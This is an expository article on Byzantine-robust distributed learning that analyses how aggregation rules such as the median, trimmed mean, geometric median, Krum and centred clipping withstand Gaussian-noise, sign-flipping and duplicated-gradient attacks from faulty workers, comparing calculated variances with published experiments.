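# Sample-duplicating and Gaussian attacks on distributed learning

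## Distributed training with faulty workers and the rules that combine their messages

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer, or worker, computes an update from its own share of the data, and a central server combines the updates and changes the model. Engineers divide the work because datasets and models have outgrown single machines. In federated learning, where the workers are phones or hospitals, dividing the work also lets private data stay with its owners. However, the server acts on whatever the workers send and cannot check how they produced it. Malicious workers can exploit this by sending random noise (a Gaussian attack) or copies of one honest worker's update (a sample-duplicating attack).

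### A training round

Training runs in synchronous rounds. At the start of round t the server holds a vector xₜ of d numbers, the model's parameters, and sends it to all n workers. Each worker picks some of its own samples (images with their correct labels, say), measures the model's error on them and computes the gradient, a vector of d numbers that points in the direction in which the error rises fastest. It sends this vector back as its message. The server turns the n messages m₁, …, mₙ into a single vector, the aggregate, by means of an aggregation rule A, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

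xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η · A(m₁, …, mₙ)

The step size η sets how far the parameters move. The server then sends xₜ₊₁ to the workers, and the next round begins. If A is the plain average, the procedure is distributed stochastic gradient descent. It is called "stochastic" because each worker uses a small random batch of its samples in each round instead of all of them.

In some methods, workers send something other than a fresh gradient. In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019), each device takes several steps on its own and returns its whole local model, so each exchange achieves more learning. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), workers send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, which is less noisy than any single gradient. In both cases, the server still receives n vectors of length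 d and has to combine them into one.

### What a Byzantine worker may do

The word "Byzantine" comes from a problem that computer scientists posed in 1982, in which generals of a Byzantine army surrounding a city must agree by messenger whether to attack, while traitors among them send false messages. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, contrast Byzantine failures with the milder case of a crash, after which a computer stops sending messages. A Byzantine worker stays in the system and may send anything. It need not be malicious. Pillutla and colleagues point out that faulty sensors and hardware bugs on cheap phones can also corrupt an update.

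Of the n workers, B are Byzantine and the other R = n − B are honest, meaning they follow the procedure. The Byzantine fraction is δ = B/n. The server is not told which workers are Byzantine.

Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows a great deal. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) assumes that the Byzantine machines have access to every data sample in the system, the programs on the workers and the server, and even the random bits that the server draws, so averaging over a secretly chosen subset of workers offers no protection. The machines can also collude. Their only restriction is that they cannot alter the data stored on the workers. These are worst-case assumptions, and an attack may need far less knowledge. An attacker can send random noise without knowing anything about the other workers, but must see a worker's message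 to copy it.

Papers differ on whether the set of Byzantine workers can change during training. Chen and colleagues let the attacker take over a different set in every round, and their workers compute gradients over all their local data. Karimireddy and colleagues keep the set fixed and show that if the attacker can change it, no method can reach the exact optimum with noisy gradients.

### How the data lie across the workers

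The damage an attack does depends heavily on how the data are divided among the workers. The data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) if all workers draw their samples from the same distribution, and non-i.i.d. if the distributions differ. Most experiments in this field use MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Variance-Reduced Federated Learning over Distributed Non-i.i.d. Data*, divide the training images among 30 workers in two ways. In the i.i.d. case, each worker gets about 2,000 images covering all ten digits. In the non-i.i.d. case, each digit goes to three workers, so each worker has images of only one digit. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, get a similar effect by sorting the images by digit and cutting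 the sorted list into equal parts, one for each honest worker.

Honest messages differ from one another for two reasons, and the split by digit changes their relative size. A worker's gradient depends on which samples happened to land in its batch; this is within-worker variation. Workers with different data also have different gradients on average, and that is between-worker variation. Write fᵢ for the average error of the model on worker i's data, ∇fᵢ for its gradient, gᵢ for the gradient on one random batch, and f for the average of the fᵢ over the honest workers. The usual assumptions put a ceiling on each kind:

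E‖gᵢ(x) − ∇fᵢ(x)‖² ≤ σ² for every honest worker i (within workers)

(1/R) Σ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ², summing over honest workers (between workers)

Here E is the average over random batches and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Under an even split, the within-worker part is usually larger, because one set of 2,000 mixed images gives much the same full gradient as another. Under the split by digit, the between-worker part usually dominates. A larger batch averages out the noise within a worker but doesn't remove the differences between workers, because a worker that holds only sevens still computes its gradient only from sevens.

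### Six aggregation rules

Suppose the model has a single parameter, so each message is one number, and there are five workers. Four honest workers send 1, 2, 4 and 5. The fifth is Byzantine and sends 100. The goal is to recover 3, the average of the four honest messages, but the server is not told which message to leave out.

The mean gives every message the same weight, so that the random errors of honest workers partly cancel:

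mean = (1/n) Σ mᵢ

The mean of the list is 22.4. The fifth worker can make the mean equal any target u by sending n·u minus the sum of the other messages. For a target of −10, it sends 5 × (−10) − 12 = −62, which gives (1 + 2 + 4 + 5 − 62)/5 = −10. The same calculation works in each of d coordinates, so a single worker can force the server to take any step. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves this for every rule that adds up the messages with fixed non-zero weights, so reweighting the workers in advance does not help. Yang and colleagues note that the attack is easy to spot when there are many workers, because the required message becomes very large.

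The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately and takes the middle value, so that a number's size matters less than its place in the order:

[median]ₖ = median of [m₁]ₖ, …, [mₙ]ₖ, for each coordinate k

It returns 4 here, and would return 4 if the outlier were a million.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the extremes and averages what remains. In each coordinate the server sorts the values and removes a fraction β from either end:

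[trimmed mean]ₖ = (1 / ((1 − 2β)n)) × sum of the remaining values of [mᵢ]ₖ

With β = 1/5, the trimmed mean drops 1 and 100 and returns (2 + 4 + 5)/3, or about 3.67. It discards an honest message along with the false one because it cuts from both ends. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analyse both this rule and the median in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Unlike the median, trimming needs an estimate of how many workers are Byzantine.

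The geometric median treats each message as a point in d-dimensional space and looks for the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

geometric median = the v that minimises Σ ‖v − mᵢ‖

In one dimension this is the ordinary median, so the answer is again 4. Chen and colleagues observe that squaring the distances would give the mean. With squared distances a message pulls on v in proportion to how far away it is, whereas with plain distances every message pulls equally hard. In several dimensions the geometric median can differ from the coordinate-wise one. For the three messages (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which would leave the model unchanged, while the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the mean. The geometric median has no closed formula, so the server approximates it with Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly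 recomputes a weighted average that gives distant messages less weight.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues introduced, returns one of the messages unchanged, namely the one whose neighbours lie closest. For each worker i the server finds the n − B − 2 other messages nearest to mᵢ and adds up the squared distances:

score(i) = Σ ‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖², over the n − B − 2 messages mⱼ nearest to mᵢ

The message with the lowest score becomes the aggregate. A simpler rule would pick the message with the smallest summed squared distance to all the others, but two colluding workers can defeat it. One sends a vector distant enough to move the average of all messages far from the honest ones, and the other sends exactly that average, which then has the lowest sum. Counting only near neighbours prevents this attack. Blanchard and colleagues prove their guarantee for n > 2B + 2 and for honest gradients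 that are i.i.d. and not too noisy. The server needs the value of B and must compare every pair of messages, so computation grows with n². A variant, MultiKrum, averages several low-scoring messages.

Centred clipping, from Karimireddy and colleagues' paper on learning from history, keeps all the messages but limits how far any of them can pull. The server starts from a guess v, normally the aggregate of the previous round, and chooses a clipping radius τ. It shortens every difference mᵢ − v that is longer than τ to length τ, and moves v by the average of the results:

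new v = v + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖mᵢ − v‖)

If the previous aggregate was 2 and τ is 3, the differences are −1, 0, 2, 3 and 98. The rule reduces the 98 to 3, averages the five differences to get 1.4, and returns 2 + 1.4 = 3.4. Whatever the fifth worker sends, it adds or subtracts at most τ/n = 0.6. The server stops after one step by default, but if it keeps repeating the step, the value settles at 3.75.

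Centred clipping depends heavily on its radius τ. If τ is so large that no message is shortened, the rule is the same as taking the mean. If τ is tiny, every message has equal influence, and repeated steps lead towards the geometric median. A good τ depends on the spread of the honest messages, which is not available to the server. Karimireddy and colleagues list choosing τ automatically as an open problem in their bucketing paper. Their proof for the rule covers Byzantine fractions only up to 0.1, although their experiments go well beyond that.

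### What "robust" promises

It is easy to be immune to Byzantine workers if nothing else counts. As Yin and colleagues remark, a server that always outputs zero is immune, and learns nothing. A useful definition has to ask how close the aggregate comes to the average of the honest messages. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure this with a robustness coefficient, the largest value that the following ratio can reach:

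‖A(m₁, …, mₙ) − honest average‖² / (average squared distance of the honest messages from their own average)

The maximum runs over all possible lists of messages and all ways of choosing which n − B of them are honest. In the example, the honest messages have a spread of 2.5. The median differs from their average by 1, so the ratio of squared error to spread is 0.4. The mean differs from it by 19.4, which gives a ratio of about 150, and a larger outlier would raise that without limit. A rule counts as robust if its coefficient is finite.

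No rule can manage this unless n > 2B, since otherwise the Byzantine workers could imitate the honest majority. Even then the coefficient is at least B/(n − 2B), which is one third for 30 workers of whom 6 are Byzantine. In this case, Bareilles and colleagues bound the coefficient between 1.4 and about 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and about 4.4 for a MultiKrum that averages 24 messages. Their definition counts one neighbour more than the original Krum does. These bounds are for the worst case, so they do not predict how the rules will rank under any particular attack.

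A robust rule's error is guaranteed to be small only relative to the spread of the honest workers' messages, so it can be large when those messages differ widely. For the geometric median, Peng and colleagues show that the expected squared error is at most C² times the sum of the within-worker and between-worker variation, where C = (2 − 2δ)/(1 − 2δ). At δ = 0.2, C² is about 7. Splitting the data by digit increases the between-worker variation and therefore weakens the guarantee even without an attack.

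### Two opposite attacks

In the Gaussian attack, each Byzantine worker sends a vector whose coordinates it draws from a normal distribution. Peng and colleagues use a mean of 0 and a standard deviation σ_a of 100 for each coordinate, but other versions exist. In the sample-duplicating attack, all Byzantine workers agree on one honest worker and send its message as their own in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues call this the mimic attack in the bucketing paper.

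Gaussian noise that large looks nothing like an honest worker's message, so a rule can limit its effect by giving little weight to messages far from the rest. A copied message is identical to one an honest worker sent. Copying makes that worker's data seem more common than they are, and a rule that gives little weight to outliers may then discount honest workers whose data are rare. It is difficult to find a rule that limits the influence of distant messages and still gives those workers their proper weight.

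## The Gaussian attack and its effect on a plain average

In the basic Gaussian attack, each Byzantine worker j replaces its gradient in every round with fresh normal noise of mean zero:

mⱼ = zⱼ, where each coordinate of zⱼ is an independent draw from N(0, σ_a²)

A Gaussian attacker needs to know only how long a message is, and the Byzantine workers don't have to collude, because each one draws its own noise. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) lists the Gaussian attack among the weaker ones and contrasts it with an "omniscient" attack, in which each Byzantine worker sums all the correct gradients, reverses the sign and multiplies the result by 10²⁰. The omniscient attacker has to read every honest message before it sends its own, and so does a Gaussian attacker that centres its noise on the honest average instead of on zero.

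### What the noise does to one step

Write ḡ for the average of the R honest messages. The mean of all n messages is then

mean = (R/n) · ḡ + (1/n) Σ zⱼ, summing over the B Byzantine workers

The honest part keeps its direction and shrinks by the factor R/n. This does little harm, since the server could undo it with a larger step size. The damage comes from the noise. Variances of independent draws add up, so in each coordinate the sum of the zⱼ has variance Bσ_a². Dividing the sum by n leaves noise with standard deviation

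s = σ_a √B / n

in every coordinate of the aggregate. Over d coordinates the squares add up as well, and the noise vector has a length close to s√d.

Xie and colleagues use σ_a = 200 and make 6 of 20 workers Byzantine. The honest average then shrinks to 0.7 of its length, and the noise per coordinate is 200 × √6 / 20, or about 24.5. The effect depends on the model. Softmax regression, the simplest model in these experiments, scores each of the ten digits with a weighted sum of an image's 784 pixel values, then converts the scores into probabilities. It has 7,840 weights, so the length of the noise vector is 24.5 × √7,840 ≈ 2,170.

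An honest gradient is tiny by comparison. For a single image, its length is the length of the pixel vector times the length of the gap between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. With pixel values between 0 and 1, these lengths are at most 28 and √2, so the gradient's length is at most about 40, and averaging over a batch cannot increase this bound. The noise is therefore at least 78 times as long as what remains of the honest average. If ḡ has length 1, the aggregate's component along ḡ is 0.7 plus noise with a standard deviation of 24.5, so about 51% of steps go the right way.

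Plain averaging fails in experiments with noise of this size. It failed when Xie and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST for 500 rounds, with results averaged over ten repetitions. It also failed for Peng and colleagues with 6 Byzantine workers out of 30, and for Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, with 4 and with 8 out of 20. The last two papers used softmax regression and tuned the step size of the plain average by hand, so a careless choice of step size does not explain the failure.

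*Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) found that a single attacker can be enough to disrupt the mean. This is consistent with the formula for s. If only one of the 20 workers sends noise with σ_a = 200, the noise per coordinate falls from 24.5 to 10, which is still far too much.

### How strong the noise is in different papers

"Gaussian attack" covers noise of very different strengths. The last column of this table applies the formula for s to four published settings.

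| Source | Noise as stated | σ_a | Byzantine workers | Noise per coordinate of a plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | standard deviation 200 | 200 | 6 of 20 | 24.5 |
| Li and colleagues | N(0, g²) with g = 10,000 | 10,000 | 4 or 8 of 20 | 1,000 or 1,414 |
| Peng and colleagues | N(0, 10000) | 100 | 6 of 30 | 8.2 |
| Gaucher and colleagues | N(0, I) | 1 | 1 of 41 | 0.024 |

The number 10,000 appears in two rows with different meanings. The second entry in N(0, 10000) is by convention a variance, so the standard deviation is 100, whereas g is a standard deviation. Common numerical libraries take the standard deviation as input, so anyone who copies 10,000 from the formula into the code gets noise a hundred times too strong. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* (2021) gives 200 as a standard deviation in one place and as a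 variance in another, which would make σ_a either 200 or about 14. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) draws noise from N(0, 10), which has a standard deviation of about 3.2 if the 10 is a variance.

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) uses the weakest setting in the table. According to the main text, a line search sets the scale of the attacks to maximise their impact, but the appendix describes such a search only for two other attacks and gives the Gaussian noise a fixed standard deviation of 1. With 7,840 parameters, one attacker among 41 workers would add a noise vector of length about 2.2 to a plain mean. Li and colleagues' strongest setting adds nearly 60,000 times as much. A defence that passes the weak test may therefore not have been tested against noise strong enough to ruin a plain mean.

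### What happens over many steps

The noise has mean zero and the server receives fresh noise in every round, so some of the errors cancel. Whether enough of them cancel depends on the step size. A model with one parameter shows how. Let the training error be (μ/2)e², where e is the distance from the best value and μ is the curvature, and ignore the honest workers' own sampling noise. With a = R/n, each round changes e as follows:

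eₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηaμ) eₜ − η εₜ, where εₜ is noise with standard deviation s

The gradient removes a fixed share of the remaining distance and the attack adds a random push. At a constant step size the two eventually balance, and the variance of e settles at

V = η s² / (aμ(2 − ηaμ)) ≈ η B σ_a² / (2μnR) for small η

The parameter therefore keeps wandering around the best value, at a typical distance that grows with √η. In Xie and colleagues' setting, with μ = 1 and step size η = 0.1, that distance is about 6.7. Cutting the step size to 0.001 reduces it to about 0.65, but removing most of the initial error then takes roughly 1,400 rounds instead of 14. Reducing the distance to 0.1 would require a step size near 0.00002 and more than 60,000 rounds for the same progress.

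This model is favorable to the average because its gradient pulls the parameter back harder the further it strays. The gradient of softmax regression, however, has a maximum length. Over 500 rounds at η = 0.1, the honest gradients could move the weights by at most about 1,400 in total, even if every one had the maximum length of 40 and all pointed the same way. The noise alone would typically carry the weights about 4,850 from where they started.

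A shrinking step size does better in principle. The classical conditions, which Xie and colleagues restate from Blanchard and colleagues, are

Σ ηₜ = ∞ and Σ ηₜ² < ∞

The steps must add up to an unlimited distance, so that the model can reach the optimum from anywhere, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that the accumulated noise stays bounded. In the one-parameter model, the choice ηₜ = 1/(aμt) satisfies both. After T rounds the error is then simply the average of T independent noise terms, divided by aμ, and its standard deviation is

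s / (aμ√T)

Under zero-mean noise of fixed strength, a plain average can still converge to the same result as without the attack, but much more slowly. With s = 24.5, a = 0.7 and μ = 1, the error is still about 1.6 after 500 rounds, and reaching 0.1 takes about 122,000 rounds. The number of rounds grows with the square of the noise, so Li and colleagues' noise of 1,414 per coordinate would require thousands of times more.

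The attacker can stop the error from shrinking by raising σ_a in proportion to √t, which requires knowing only the round number t.

Blanchard and colleagues' definition of resilience also separates direction from size. The expected aggregate must point roughly along the true gradient, and the aggregate's size must stay within a bound set by the size of honest gradients. Under zero-mean noise, the expected mean is (R/n) times the true gradient, so a plain average meets the direction requirement, but it fails the size requirement because nothing limits σ_a.

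### Why independent noise wastes most of its workers

Independent draws partly cancel across workers as well as across rounds. If B workers each send their own noise, the noise in the mean grows as √B. If they agree on one random vector z and all send that, nothing cancels between them and it grows as B:

independent noise: σ_a √B / n

one agreed vector: σ_a B / n

If 6 of 20 workers attack with σ_a = 200, the noise they add to the average has a standard deviation of 24.5 per coordinate when they draw independently and 60 when they all send the same draw. To send the same draw, they need a shared random seed but no knowledge of the honest messages. The attackers in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) also send identical messages. By default, 5 of 25 workers send copies of one forged message, but they use statistics of the honest messages to forge it.

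Sending the same vector in every round increases the damage further. In the one-parameter model, the error then settles at −Bz/(Rμ), a distance of about 86 for z = 200 and μ = 1. This doesn't depend on the step size, so lowering the step size doesn't help. Gaucher and colleagues' bound for gradient descent with a robust rule also includes a remaining error that is independent of the step size, caused by differences between honest workers.

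In some versions of the Gaussian attack, the noise has a nonzero mean, which acts as a vector shared by all the attackers. In *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning*, the mean is either 0 or −10⁸. With the negative mean, 24 Byzantine workers out of 50 shift every coordinate of a plain average by −4.8 × 10⁷. Random variation with a standard deviation of 200 makes no practical difference at that scale.

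However, a large vector sent by all the Byzantine workers does damage only if it points in a direction that affects the model's predictions. Li and colleagues had all Byzantine workers send the number 100 in every coordinate. With 8 of 20 workers, this shifts each coordinate of the mean by 40, yet plain averaging still worked. They attribute this to the structure of softmax regression. Adding the same amount to every weight raises the scores of all ten digits equally, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Most random noise does change these differences, since on average only a tenth of its squared length falls in directions that shift all ten scores equally.

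### Noise compared with sign-flipping

Many of the same experiments include sign-flipping, which does have a harmful direction. A Byzantine worker computes its correct message and sends it multiplied by a negative number −k. If the data are i.i.d., the expected mean is

((R − kB)/n) × the true gradient

In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026), the Byzantine workers only reverse the sign (k = 1). With an honest majority the factor stays positive, so this version slows learning under a plain average but does not reverse it. Li and colleagues use k = 4. With 4 Byzantine workers out of 20, the factor is zero and the model has no expected movement. With 8, the factor is −1 and the server moves up the error surface as fast as it would normally move down. Peng and colleagues use k = 5 with 6 Byzantine workers out of 30, which gives a factor of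 −0.2. Plain averaging failed in all three cases. A shrinking step size would not help, because the average step is zero or points the wrong way.

Sign-flipping achieves this with messages only four or five times as long as honest ones. A Gaussian message with σ_a = 200 has a length of about 17,700 in softmax regression, where no honest gradient is longer than 40.

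## Why robust rules withstand large Gaussian noise

Under a robust rule, a message's influence stops growing once it is far enough from the others. Raising σ_a from 200 to 10,000 therefore adds almost no damage. The remaining damage depends on the number of noisy messages and their directions.

Suppose 20 workers have i.i.d. data and 6 of them are Byzantine with σ_a = 200. In a single coordinate, one honest gradient has standard deviation h around the true gradient. If the server knew which 14 workers were honest and averaged their messages, the error in each coordinate would have variance h²/14, or about 0.071h², which is the benchmark for the rules.

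### Sorting the values in each coordinate

The median of 20 values is the average of the 10th and 11th. Honest values occupy a narrow band near zero and the noise spreads over hundreds, so in almost every coordinate all six noisy values fall outside the band. If K of them lie above the honest values and 6 − K below, the 10th and 11th values are honest ones with ranks

4 + K and 5 + K out of 14

With K = 3, the result is the honest median. With K = 6, the worst case on one side, it is the average of the 10th and 11th honest values. More generally, Xie and colleagues prove that the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values as long as fewer than half of the values are Byzantine.

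Each noisy value is about equally likely to land above or below the band, so K behaves like the number of heads in six coin tosses. It equals 3 in 31% of coordinates, 2 or 4 in 47%, and 0 or 6 in 3%. If the honest values are normally distributed, K = 4 raises the expected result by 0.18h and K = 6 raises it by 0.56h. These shifts go up in some coordinates and down in others. Together with the median's ordinary sampling error, they give a variance of about 0.15h², roughly twice the benchmark.

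The trimmed mean cuts six values from each end and averages the remaining eight. The top cut removes K noisy values and 6 − K honest ones, and the bottom cut removes the other noisy values and K honest ones. Together they discard all the noise and six honest values, leaving the honest values with ranks K + 1 to K + 8. Their average has a variance of about 0.14h².

Trimming works only if the server cuts enough values. If there are six Byzantine workers but the server assumes five and cuts five values from each end, a noisy value survives whenever all six fall on the same side. In softmax regression, this happens in about 245 of the 7,840 coordinates per round. The resulting error vector has a length of nearly 80, twice the maximum length of an honest gradient.

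Two related rules avoid discarding honest values. For each coordinate, Xie and colleagues' "mean around median" averages the n − B values nearest to the median, and *Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) averages the n − B values nearest to the trimmed mean. Here n − B is 14. The median and trimmed mean both lie among the honest values and the noise is far away, so the 14 nearest values are almost always the 14 honest ones. Both rules then return the honest average.

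### Distances between whole messages

Krum compares entire messages. A noisy message and an honest one are about σ_a√d apart, which is 17,700 in softmax regression. Two noisy messages are further apart, about σ_a√(2d) or 25,000, because their variances add, so noisy messages don't form a cluster. Over 7,840 coordinates, the squared length of a noise vector typically deviates from its average by only 1.6%, so a whole noisy message almost never lands among the honest ones by chance, although a single noisy coordinate can land among the honest values.

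Krum's score here is the sum of a message's squared distances to its 12 nearest neighbours, and an honest message has 13 honest neighbours. With honest gradients no longer than 40, any two are at most 80 apart, so an honest message scores at most 12 × 80² = 76,800. A noisy message's nearest neighbours are also honest messages, but they are so far away that it scores about 3.8 billion. Sending one agreed vector doesn't help the attackers much, because each copy would have five neighbours at distance zero but seven distant honest ones, and would still score about 2.2 billion.

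Krum thus picks a single honest gradient, so the variance is about h², 14 times the benchmark. If each worker uses a batch of 32 images, the server's step uses 32 images instead of the 448 used in the honest average. MultiKrum reduces this variance because it can average up to 14 low-scoring messages without including any Gaussian noise.

### Limiting each worker's pull

At the geometric median, the pulls of all the messages cancel, and each pull has length one. The six noisy pulls point in nearly perpendicular directions, so together they have a length of about √6, or 2.4, instead of 6. The honest messages offset this after a small displacement Δ from their average. If r is the typical distance of an honest message from that average, the balance is

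14 · Δ / √(r² + Δ²) = √6

which gives Δ ≈ 0.18r. This adds about 0.03h² to the benchmark, for a total variance of 0.10h².

Under centred clipping, six noisy differences cut to length τ and pointing in random directions move the aggregate by about

τ√B / n = 0.12τ

and by at most 0.3τ if they all point the same way. With τ = 40 the typical error has a length of about 5, compared with 2,170 for the plain average. If τ is large enough to leave the honest messages unshortened, a single clipping step also closes only 14/20 of the gap between the server's starting guess and the honest average. Repeated steps close the rest of this gap, with a noise displacement of about 0.17τ. Only a radius above roughly 18,000 would leave most of the noise unclipped.

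Li and colleagues limit influence differently in RSA. Each worker trains its own local model and sends it to the server. For each coordinate, the server checks only whether the worker's value is higher or lower than its own, then moves towards it by a fixed amount ηλ, where λ is a constant set in advance. The size of a false value therefore has no effect. Six random values push the server by about ηλ√6 per coordinate, or by 6ηλ if they all lie on the same side of its value. The drawback is that λ has to be chosen. In their tests, a small λ left workers relying on their own data and slowed learning, while a large one also increased the error.

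### How the rules ranked in experiments

The two papers by Xie and colleagues use exactly this attack on a small neural network with two hidden layers. The table lists their results beside the calculated variances, which assume normally distributed honest gradients.

| Rule | Variance per coordinate | Result with 6 of 20 workers sending noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean around median | 0.071h² | As without an attack |
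| Phocas | 0.071h² | As without an attack |
| Geometric median | 0.10h² | As without an attack |
| Trimmed mean | 0.14h² | Slightly slower |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.15h² | Slightly slower |
| MultiKrum | 0.071h² to h² | Slightly slower |
| Krum | h² | Among the slowest in one paper, slightly slower in the other |
| Plain mean | about 600 | Fails |

The calculated order matches the observed one, although the gaps between the robust rules were tiny. The order was nearly the same without an attack, with Krum again among the slowest, the median slightly slow, and the geometric median as good as averaging. The experiment therefore mostly measures how much each rule slows training in normal operation.

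Under Gaussian noise, Phocas learned faster than the trimmed mean, although its worst-case guarantee is weaker. For these numbers of workers, the bounds in *Phocas* allow a squared error of 3.1 times the variance of one honest gradient for the trimmed mean, 22 times for Phocas and 444 times for Krum. All three rules' errors stay far below these bounds.

Under Li and colleagues' much stronger noise (σ_a = 10,000), RSA and the geometric median did about equally well, and both beat the median and Krum. The same two methods were also clearly ahead without an attack. The normal model does not explain why the median did so badly without an attack, since its variance is then only about one and a half times that of the mean. A likely reason is that gradients in softmax regression are far from normal. If a pixel is lit in 1% of images, 72% of batches of 32 images have no image with that pixel lit,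 and these batches give a gradient of zero for the pixel's weights. The median gradient is then usually zero, so those weights hardly change.

*Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracies for a small convolutional network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, with 20 workers and σ_a = 200.

| Rule | 25% Byzantine | 50% Byzantine |
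|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 85.40% | 86.78% |
| Their own rule, BrSGD | 84.56% | 83.29% |
| Krum | 79.56% | 79.62% |
| Plain mean | 9.93% | 9.93% |

BrSGD, which filters out messages far from the median and averages the rest, reached 84.16% without an attack. Differences of one or two points are therefore probably due to chance, but Krum's deficit of about five points is consistent with the accuracy lost by relying on one gradient. Some other figures in the same results are hard to believe. When 10% of the workers multiplied their gradients by 10¹⁰, the plain mean supposedly still reached 85.87%, although its steps should have been about a billion times too long.

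*Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* tests Byzantine fractions close to one half, with 20, 22 and 24 Byzantine workers out of 50 on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. Its own rule, ParSGD, averages the median with the B values nearest to it. ParSGD and the median were almost equally accurate, but ParSGD fluctuated less with 24 attackers. The median's greater fluctuation fits the rank argument, by which its variance rises to about three times that of the honest average when 24 of 50 workers send noise. The evidence on Krum is contradictory. The paper calls it the best rule under Gaussian noise on MNIST, then concludes that only the median and ParSGD converged correctly across all the tests.

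Noise strength matters much more for a defence that rejects nothing. *LEGATO* (Varma, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) mixes each worker's current gradient with an average of its recent ones, relying more on the past in layers whose gradients vary a lot, and then combines the results from all workers. With ten rounds in memory, this can reduce the noise in one step by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2, so the error still grows in proportion to σ_a. Every noisy draw also returns in later rounds as part of the average, so the method smooths the steps but does little about the noise that accumulates over many rounds.

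Varma and colleagues tested 4 attackers among 25 workers. With σ_a = 20, LEGATO clearly beat Krum and the median. With σ_a = 100, it still beat Krum but moved slightly ahead of the median only after 175 rounds. This comparison is weak evidence of how well Krum and the median resist noise, because each worker held images of a single digit and both rules did badly even without an attack. With i.i.d. data, both withstood σ_a = 20. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that LEGATO is weak against extreme outliers, but consider this a lesser concern because such messages are obvious. A server could remove them with a simple limit on length, but LEGATO does not include one.

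### A test that weak rules can pass

Passing this test shows that large messages in random directions don't ruin training under a defence. Even a rule with no guarantee against Byzantine workers can pass. Xie and colleagues tested one such rule, the medoid, which selects the message with the smallest total distance to all the others, and it still made reasonable progress under Gaussian noise. It selects an honest message because an honest message's total distance to the others is about 106,000, nearly all of it due to the six noisy messages, while a noisy message's total is about 373,000.

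The results change under the omniscient attack, in which the Byzantine workers all send messages pointing in the same direction. The geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean all converged to bad solutions. They failed because all six false values lie on the wrong side of the honest ones in every coordinate, not because the false messages are enormously long, since these rules limit the effect of length. The median shifts by about 0.56h against the gradient every time, and the trimmed mean by 0.65h. Wherever the true gradient is smaller than that shift, the server moves the wrong way. Mean around median and Phocas discarded the false values and trained as if there were no attack, while Krum was slower.

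An attack with small messages can even make a robust rule perform worse than plain averaging. Varma and colleagues had 11 of 25 workers send the honest average multiplied by −0.001. This defeated Krum because the identical messages formed a tight cluster. The attack did little harm to the plain average, which kept its direction and shrank to 56% of the honest average's length.

Gaussian noise is far from the worst case that robustness coefficients cover. For 6 Byzantine workers out of 20, a formula in Gaucher and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the geometric median a coefficient of 12.25. Under independent Gaussian noise, the corresponding ratio is only about 0.03, about 400 times lower. Gaucher and colleagues' variant of centred clipping has a better coefficient of 6, but its guarantee holds only when fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine, whereas the geometric median's extends to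 one half.

### Half of the workers or more

The guarantees for robust rules end when half the workers are attackers, but large Gaussian noise often fails even when attackers are in the majority. With 10 of 20 workers sending noise, the median in each coordinate is the average of two neighbouring honest values unless all ten noisy values fall on the same side of the honest ones, which happens in 0.2% of coordinates. This explains how the median reached 86.78% accuracy in Li, Chen and colleagues' test. When the same ten workers instead multiplied their gradients by 10¹⁰, accuracy fell to 9.80%, no better than guessing. Gradients from i.i.d. data tend to agree in sign, so the ten false values were much more likely to fall on one side.

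The same reasoning applies to 14 noisy workers out of 20. The coordinate-wise median would include noise in about 18% of coordinates. The geometric median would stay near the honest messages, because 14 pulls in random directions have a combined length of about 3.7 and the six honest workers can offset up to 6. Krum, if the server gave it the correct B, would compare each message with its four nearest neighbours, and each honest message has five other honest messages near it. A defence could therefore survive a majority of noisy workers but still fail against a majority that colludes.

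*LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) addresses the colluding case by having the server keep a list of models instead of a single one. In each round, the server picks one model and one worker at random and adds the updated model to the list. Each worker then votes for one entry, and honest workers choose the model with the lowest error on their own data. The server drops the entry with the fewest votes. If a fraction γ of the workers is honest, the list needs at least 1/γ entries, rounded down.

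With 6 honest workers out of 20, the list holds three models, plus the new one during a vote. If the honest workers agree, their choice gets six votes. To eliminate it, the attackers would have to give each of the other three models at least six votes, or 18 in total, but they have only 14. A worker that sends Gaussian noise spoils only the new copy, and the original stays on the list.

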